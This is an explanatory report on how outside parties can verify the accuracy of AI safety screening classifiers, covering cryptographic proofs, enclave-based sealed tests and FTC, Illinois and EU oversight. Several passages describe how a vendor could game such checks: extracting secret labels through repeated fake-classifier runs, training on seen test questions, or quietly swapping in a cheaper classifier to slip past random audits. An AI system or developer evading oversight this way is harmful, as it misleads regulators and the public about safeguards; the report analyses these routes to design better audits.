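Two parties can also use secure multi-party computation to calculate a score together without an enclave. To hide the number 7, for example, the tester can split it into 52 and −45 and give the vendor only one of them. Each side can do additions on its own part, and the answer appears only when they combine the results. Multiplication is harder because it requires the two computers to exchange messages, and a language model needs an enormous number of multiplications.

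Rajore and colleagues measured how much time and data transfer this requires. BERT took 1.32 seconds per item, nearly a thousand times longer than without protection, and the two computers exchanged about 0.8 gigabytes per item. At that rate, a test of 2,000 questions with BERT would take about 44 minutes and transfer 1.6 terabytes. Llama-2 7B needed about 12 seconds and 39 gigabytes per item.

A tester who distrusts chip manufacturers might accept that overhead for a small classifier. But the efficient version of the method assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. It also requires both sides to know the classifier's general design, though not its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

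### What a zero-knowledge proof can show

A vendor can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues applied this to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The vendor proves, roughly, that it has a model whose weights match a published hash and that this model gives the claimed results on a given set of questions. The method works for any standard neural network, whereas earlier researchers had built such proofs for particular kinds of model.

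The method turns the model into a very large set of equations, at least one for each small step of its calculation. The vendor runs the model as usual and records every intermediate number. These numbers satisfy all the equations only if the vendor ran the right model on the right question.

The vendor encodes the numbers as polynomials (expressions such as x³ + 2x), and a checker tests whether the polynomials match at a random point, because checking each equation would take too long and reveal the weights. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the checker picks from about 2²⁵⁵ possible points, a false claim has roughly one chance in 2²³⁵ of passing. Other cryptographic methods keep the weights hidden and stop the vendor from changing its numbers after it learns the point.

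The vendor can publish a proof for every question, but this reveals each of the model's answers. South and colleagues describe an additional proof that reveals only the accuracy, or the counts of each kind of right and wrong answer.

This would suit the original nuclear test quite well. Anthropic could publish hashes of the prompts, the labels and the classifier, and NNSA could confirm that the hash of the prompts matched the set it had reviewed. Anthropic would then prove that the classifier had flagged, say, 219 of 231 concerning prompts and none of 85 benign ones. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the prompts. But the proof would confirm only Anthropic's count, which is probably correct and is the part of the claim that people have least reason to doubt. Readers still wouldn't know how hard the prompts were or whether Anthropic had used them before.

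A sealed test is a worse fit because the vendor normally has to see the questions. The vendor creates the proof by running its classifier on them, and the proof hides only the weights from the other side. South and colleagues mention private benchmarks that appear in public only as a hash, which hides the questions from readers but not from the company that runs the model. After one such test, the vendor could train on all the questions it had seen.

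### Why a small classifier is cheaper to prove

Zero-knowledge proofs used to be far too slow for language models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to produce one proof for nanoGPT, a toy model with 250,000 parameters (weights). Checking the proof took under three seconds.

Researchers have since made the proofs much faster. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof time of 14 seconds on a laptop for a nanoGPT of the same size, and *NanoZK* (2026) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) extend the work to GPT-2. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest models, and its protocol also requires the vendor to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the questions.

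| Source | Model and parameters | Time for one proof | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | Needs a 219-gigabyte proving file |
| *Jolt Atlas* | nanoGPT, 250,000 | 14 seconds | Laptop |
| *NanoZK* | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | About 14 minutes | Projected from smaller tests |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | 104 seconds | 16 tokens of text |
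| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 526 seconds | 16 tokens of text |
| Liang and colleagues | Four models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | 512 tokens, one GPU, sum of separate measurements |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds | As above |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different machines and lengths of text. Sixteen tokens is about a dozen words, much shorter than most conversations a screening classifier has to read. Liang and colleagues' figures are the most impressive but need the most caution, because they timed each type of operation separately on artificial data and added up the results. Their totals are therefore estimates for a complete proof. The totals also exclude the time for committing to the weights, which a vendor has to do only once per model and which takes two to four minutes for the smaller models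 and roughly half an hour for the largest.

If those estimates hold, a vendor could fairly easily prove the test score of a classifier with about a billion parameters. At 50 seconds per question, 316 prompts would take about four and a half hours on one GPU, and 2,000 would take 28 hours. A classifier also usually needs less computation than a chatbot because it can score a text in one pass, while a chatbot needs a separate calculation for each token it writes.

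Surveys of the field are less optimistic, but they assess a harder task. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates zero-knowledge proofs for AI as "Requires R&D" and finds that none of the four vendors it examined offers them as a product. It considers proving each answer from a leading chatbot, which would cost far too much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise describes current industry systems as early-stage and no replacement for ordinary high-volume service. A one-off test of a small classifier needs only a few thousand proofs, and no user is waiting while the computer generates them.

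### A test for a screening classifier

A test that hides the questions and labels from the vendor, and the classifier from the tester, could combine parts of these designs:

1. The vendor publishes a hash of the classifier, its threshold and any software that prepares text for it.
2. The tester chooses the questions and publishes a hash of each one with its label, along with the total numbers of concerning and benign questions.
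3. Both sides read and approve a short scoring program. It sends each question to the classifier, applies the threshold and compares the result with the label.
4. Both sides check the enclave's attestation, then upload their encrypted files. The program stops if any file doesn't match its hash.
5. The program releases one result, consisting of the number of concerning questions flagged and the number of benign questions flagged. The enclave signs it and shuts down, which destroys the keys to everything else.
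6. A public log records every run, including those that fail or that somebody cancels.

The vendor cannot fit its classifier to the questions because of the order of the first two steps. The log prevents the vendor from testing ten versions and announcing only the best.

#### How repeated scores reveal labels

Even two totals can reveal secret labels if the vendor can run the test as often as it likes. Suppose a vendor knows the wording of four questions but not their labels, perhaps because it wrote the questions and a government expert labelled them. It submits three fake classifiers in turn. The first flags only questions 1 and 2, the second only 1 and 3, and the third only 2, 3 and 4. The program reports that they flagged one, two and one concerning questions, respectively.

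The second result means that questions 1 and 3 are both concerning. Question 2 must then be benign given the first result, and question 4 must be benign given the third. The vendor has learned four labels from three totals, and the same three submissions would work for any combination of labels. This matters most for labels that depend on classified knowledge, because such a label can itself disclose a secret.

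A vendor that has never seen the questions can still use the scores to learn about their content. It could submit a program that flags any question mentioning a certain material, and the result would show how many of the concerning questions mention it. Rejecting obviously fake classifiers wouldn't prevent this, because the vendor could run its real classifier once, then run a copy altered to ignore that material, and learn nearly as much from the drop in the score.

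The tester therefore has to limit the number of runs. A run on a set the size of the reconstructed nuclear test, with 231 concerning and 85 benign questions, has 232 × 86, or 19,952, possible results. That is about 2 to the power of 14.3, so one run can reveal at most as much information as 14.3 yes-or-no answers. Recovering all 316 labels would take about 261 such answers, and so at least 19 runs. Three runs are far too few to expose the whole set, but the vendor could still use them to learn some labels it particularly wanted.

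Publishing recall to the nearest whole percentage point helps a little. Each concerning question in that set changes recall by 0.43 percentage points, so rounding would often hide the effect of a single question. The tester should also refuse to score subsets and should retire the questions after a few runs. Luck and colleagues similarly warn against reusing test data when the vendor can learn much about it during an audit. The drawback of retiring questions is that experts have to keep writing new ones.

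### What a valid proof leaves open

A perfect proof that a classifier caught 95% of the concerning questions doesn't show that the questions resemble real use or that the experts labelled them correctly. South and colleagues likewise consider their own method only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

It also doesn't show that the vendor runs the tested classifier on its live service. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by running the live model in an enclave too, where it has to match the hash in the public log. A vendor could do the same with its classifier, but readers would know only that the approved version was running, not whether every conversation went through it or whether the surrounding software stopped an answer after a flag. The vendor would also need a new test whenever it retrained the classifier, because any change to the weights changes the hash.

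South and colleagues propose random challenges as a check that takes less computation. A user or auditor picks a past result, and the vendor has to prove that the tested model produces the same output from the same input. This works fairly well for chatbots, since two models rarely write identical answers, but badly for a classifier that outputs only "flag" or "don't flag". If a vendor secretly switched to a cheaper classifier that gave the same label on 99.9% of conversations, 50 random challenges would have only about a 5% chance of exposing the switch.

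Auditors could do much better by challenging the exact score. Two classifiers may both label a conversation benign, but they are unlikely to give it the same score to six decimal places. The vendor would have to save the scores as the classifier produced them, and commit to them so that it couldn't replace them later. The auditor would have to allow for small rounding differences, because zero-knowledge systems such as the one by Liang and colleagues use a quantised copy of the model.

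### Classified questions

It is unsettled whether a commercial enclave could lawfully hold classified nuclear questions. The federal rules described earlier limit Restricted Data, whether electronic or on paper, to people with a clearance and a need to know. They don't establish that encryption inside a commercial chip would satisfy the government, and the papers on enclave testing don't address classified material. Until the Department of Energy or NNSA says otherwise, a tester should assume that the questions must stay in an approved facility.

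An enclave could still be useful inside a classified facility. The government already controls who can see the questions there, so the enclave would protect the vendor's classifier. Anthropic could send an encrypted copy of the classifier to a government machine, check the attestation, and let cleared staff run the test without giving them the weights. The classifier's hash would identify the tested version, and a reviewer would clear the two totals before anyone outside saw them. The government would have to approve the hardware and allow the attestation to leave the building, but the classified questions could stay inside.

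## What the law requires of an accuracy claim

A US company that advertises an accuracy figure must already have evidence for it, even if it never publishes that evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces this rule and has brought cases over an AI-text detector, face recognition software and a weapons scanner. None of these cases involved a classifier for dangerous questions, but all three centered on problems like those in the nuclear test. Newer laws instead have auditors or regulators examine a vendor's safety work directly.

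### Evidence before the claim

In a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision, the FTC wrote that advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they make it. "96% accurate" is an objective claim because evidence can support or refute it. The FTC reasons that a company making such a claim implies that it has support, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. Making the claim without support is therefore deceptive in itself. A vendor that announced 95% recall before running any tests would have broken the rule even if its first test later confirmed the figure, though the FTC might then see little point in suing.

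How much evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. If an advertisement uses a phrase like "tests prove", the company must have at least the tests it mentions. Otherwise the FTC weighs several factors, including the consequences of a false claim, the cost of getting evidence and the amount that experts consider reasonable. For a weapons classifier these factors conflict, since a false claim could be very harmful but expert-written test questions are expensive.

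Safety claims face a stricter standard. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about a product's safety features. A screening classifier could count as a safety feature, but it mainly protects people other than the customer, so it is unclear whether the standard applies.

Companies also need evidence for claims they only imply, if a reasonable reader would infer them. Anthropic presumably has records to support its 96% figure, read literally, but they wouldn't support the wider reading that the classifier catches 96% of dangerous questions in real use.

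### Workado's 98% detector

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. On its website, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. From September 2023 to August 2024, an unlimited subscription cost $49 a month.

According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, built and trained the model behind the tool. They made it for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no blog posts or Wikipedia entries. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the students' published results on academic text. It never tested the tool on marketing copy, which its customers mostly wanted to check.

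The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

The second of these figures is recall, but the FTC called it an "accuracy rate" in its press release of April 2025, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison is unfair to the detector. Suppose both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. Accuracy would then be the average of the recall and the share of human texts that the detector correctly passed. If x is that share,

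(53.2% + x) / 2 = 74.5%, so x = 95.8%.

The detector would have wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts, while a coin flip would flag half of them. The 4% is a rough estimate because the FTC describes 74.5% as the best result, so the two figures may come from different tests. Workado's claim was far too high by either measure. The case shows that even a regulator can confuse accuracy with recall, much as Axios at first confused the two kinds of error in the nuclear test.

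#### What the final order covers

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued the final order on 21 August 2025 after a 3–0 vote. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order doesn't ban the detector or set a minimum accuracy.

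Workado must also keep the records behind any such claim. The FTC lists these records in unusual detail, and several cover information missing from Anthropic's account of the nuclear test.

| Records Workado must keep | Matching gap in the nuclear test |
|---|---|
| The distribution of classes in the test data | How many prompts were concerning and how many benign |
| Steps taken to keep training and test data from overlapping | Whether the final score came from prompts that nobody had used to revise the classifier |
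| Reasons why the test data suits the expected use | How many prompts were disguised, and how they compare with real questions |
| Statistical analyses, including early ones and confusion matrices (tables of right and wrong answers by class) | The exact error counts and the scores of earlier versions |
| Tests and complaints that cast doubt on the claim | How often the classifier wrongly flagged news conversations |

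FTC staff can demand these records in writing, and Workado then has 10 days to produce them. Staff may also pose as customers. Each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC's April 2025 release.

These duties bind only Workado, and the order doesn't require the company to publish its records. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to post the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined both requests. It agreed that evidence "can include independent testing" but thought the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint.

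The process was also slow. The order became final 14 months after Workado stopped running the advertisements in June 2024. A vendor could easily replace the disputed version of a screening classifier before a case about it ended.

### IntelliVision and the public NIST results

The FTC could check IntelliVision's claims more easily because the company had submitted its algorithms to NIST's face recognition tests. IntelliVision sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. It told trade customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and it advertised "zero gender or racial bias".

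NIST had published the results, so the FTC could compare them with the advertisements. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleges that as of December 2023 the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best on one standard measure, the rate at which software fails to match two photos of the same person. Error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC announced the complaint in December 2024, and the settlement became final in January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims*, 2025).

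No known public ranking of this kind covers classifiers that screen weapons questions. If a vendor advertised the most accurate nuclear classifier in the industry, the FTC could ask for the vendor's evidence but couldn't check the claim against a public ranking. A sealed test would therefore help with enforcing the law as well as comparing classifiers.

IntelliVision also claimed to have trained on millions of faces, but the FTC's complaint alleges that it used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. A vendor that expanded 20 expert questions into 300 prompts and then advertised 300 expert questions would be making a similar mistake. Anthropic avoided this by explaining that it had generated its prompts from NNSA's examples.

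Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that IntelliVision had used "bias", a word with several meanings, without defining it and therefore needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. He declined to decide what the word ought to mean. His argument applies quite well to "accuracy". A vendor that advertises "96% accurate" without explanation might need to show that its classifier catches about 96% of dangerous questions, because many readers will take the phrase that way. Anthropic's research post mostly avoids this ambiguity, but its main announcement doesn't.

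### Evolv's sensitivity settings and its outside test

Evolv makes walk-through scanners that schools and stadiums use to find weapons. The company advertised that people could pass through without emptying their pockets or taking off their backpacks. In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv in federal court and filed a proposed settlement at the same time.

The allegations concern both missed weapons and false alarms. The FTC cites a seven-inch knife that reportedly got past a school's scanner in October 2022 and was then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Ferguson's separate statement on Evolv summarises the complaint as alleging that the scanners missed guns and knives at average settings and lost much of their advantage over metal detectors at higher ones. A vendor of a screening classifier could mislead readers in the same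 way by reporting its recall at a low threshold and its false positive rate at a high one. Both figures would be correct, but a customer could not get both at the same threshold.

Evolv had also promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". As Ferguson describes the complaint, Evolv failed to disclose that it had helped design the experiment, had worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and had sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting tests or their results and lets some schools cancel their contracts.

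In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv says the FTC objected only to its past marketing and did not challenge the "core efficacy" of its products. That is hard to reconcile with the allegation that Evolv made false claims about how well its scanners worked, though the settlement does allow the company to keep selling them.

A vendor can take part in a test without deceiving anyone if it tells readers that it did. Anthropic describes NNSA as a partner that helped build the nuclear classifier and reviewed the results. If Anthropic had advertised that review as independent validation, the Evolv case would be a much closer precedent.

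### How far the cases reach a safety classifier

All three companies sold the product they described. Anthropic doesn't sell its nuclear classifier separately, so the FTC would have to show that a claim about it matters to customers of Claude. In a guide for businesses, the FTC calls a claim material if it is important to a consumer's decision to buy or use a product, and gives performance, features and safety as examples. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care how many nuclear weapons questions it blocks, but a hospital's nuclear medicine department might care a great deal about Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate medical discussions.

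The FTC would probably have a stronger argument about the biology classifier. Anthropic cites that classifier's unpublished false positive rate as one reason for charging for some blocked requests, so the claim affects what customers pay.

The form of the claim is another obstacle. The FTC's policy covers claims about an advertised product "however conveyed", but Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv all made their claims in marketing. Anthropic could argue that its post reports a preliminary research result. The FTC could reply that a company writing about its product's safeguards on its own website is promoting the product. The three cases don't resolve this, because none involved a research post and all ended in settlements.

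Workado is the closest precedent, because the FTC objected to a company using a score from one kind of text to describe performance on another. Anthropic is in a better position than Workado was, because it ran its own test, called the results preliminary and tried the classifier on live traffic. It would need evidence to support its statement that the classifier works well on that traffic, including records of how many conversations the classifier flagged and how many of those flags were wrong, and some evidence about the conversations it missed. The FTC could ask for all of this privately, so if the records were good enough, Anthropic would have met its legal duty without readers learning anything more.

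#### Evidence that requires a clearance

The FTC usually seeks evidence through a private letter or, if necessary, a formal civil investigative demand. It should be able to review the synthetic nuclear prompts without serious difficulty, since Anthropic's staff wrote and read them. Controls on unclassified nuclear information could still limit who sees them. FTC staff could count the prompts, check whether Anthropic had reused them and recalculate the score without learning any weapons secrets.

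Checking the labels is harder. If a label depends on Restricted Data, FTC staff could learn why an expert chose it only if they had clearances and a need to know. The FTC's policy is to rely on the findings of other government agencies "to the greatest extent possible", and NNSA is the obvious agency here. But NNSA is a partner in the project, so the FTC would be asking it to vouch for its own partner's claim. Cleared experts from another part of government would be a better choice.

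### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York. It is the first to require independent audits.

The law takes effect in January 2027. Starting a year later, each large developer of frontier models must hire an auditor every year. The law firm Clark Hill explains that the auditor must know about frontier-model safety, have no financial conflicts, and assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law.

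An auditor could probably demand a classifier's test questions and error counts if the vendor holds them. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law ensures that auditors get all necessary materials if they follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring each large developer to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks and the measures against them. If a vendor's framework relies on a screening classifier, an auditor would have good reason to ask how the vendor tested it. But a state law can't give anyone a federal clearance, so most auditors still couldn't see questions containing Restricted Data.

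An auditor with access to the counts may not judge them. Suppose a vendor promises in its framework to test its nuclear classifier before each release and to investigate if recall falls below 90%. The auditor could confirm that the vendor ran the test and that the classifier caught 219 of 231 concerning prompts. The vendor would have kept its promise even if all 231 prompts were easy. An auditor who knew the field might point this out, but a compliance audit doesn't necessarily require it.

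The public will see only a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, which the developer must post and send to the state within 30 days of receiving the audit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version. A vendor could therefore redact its miss rate as a security risk, and officials might need to go to court to learn whether the redaction was justified.

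Private citizens can't sue under the Act, but the state can seek civil penalties. The bill also exempts some related information from freedom of information requests. A researcher who suspects a published recall figure is wrong can complain to the state but can't use the Act to get the test records.

### California, the EU and the White House accord

In July 2026, DLA Piper described the Illinois statute as the only US AI law that required third-party audits. Neither of two California bills on the subject had created such a duty by then. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. A certifier could have required access to test questions and error counts before certifying a vendor, but vendors wouldn't have had to seek certification. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. That would have helped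 in deciding which auditors to trust, but it wouldn't have given them a right to a vendor's data. In discussing independent audits under consideration elsewhere, DLA Piper also mentions the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Article 91 allows it to request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means. It can fine a company that refuses these requests.

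Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. If a provider relied on a screening classifier to do this, the Commission could reasonably ask for the company's test questions and how many mistakes the classifier made. It could also run its own questions through the system, which an Illinois auditor checking compliance may never do. A provider might argue that Article 92 covers the model and not a separate classifier, but the Commission could still request information about the classifier under Article 91. US limits on sharing Restricted Data abroad would still prevent the Commission from obtaining classified nuclear questions.

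The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an auditor can't use it to force a company to hand over test questions or error counts. But if a company falsely told its customers that it had followed the accord, the FTC could treat that statement as deceptive, as it did with Evolv's description of its outside test.
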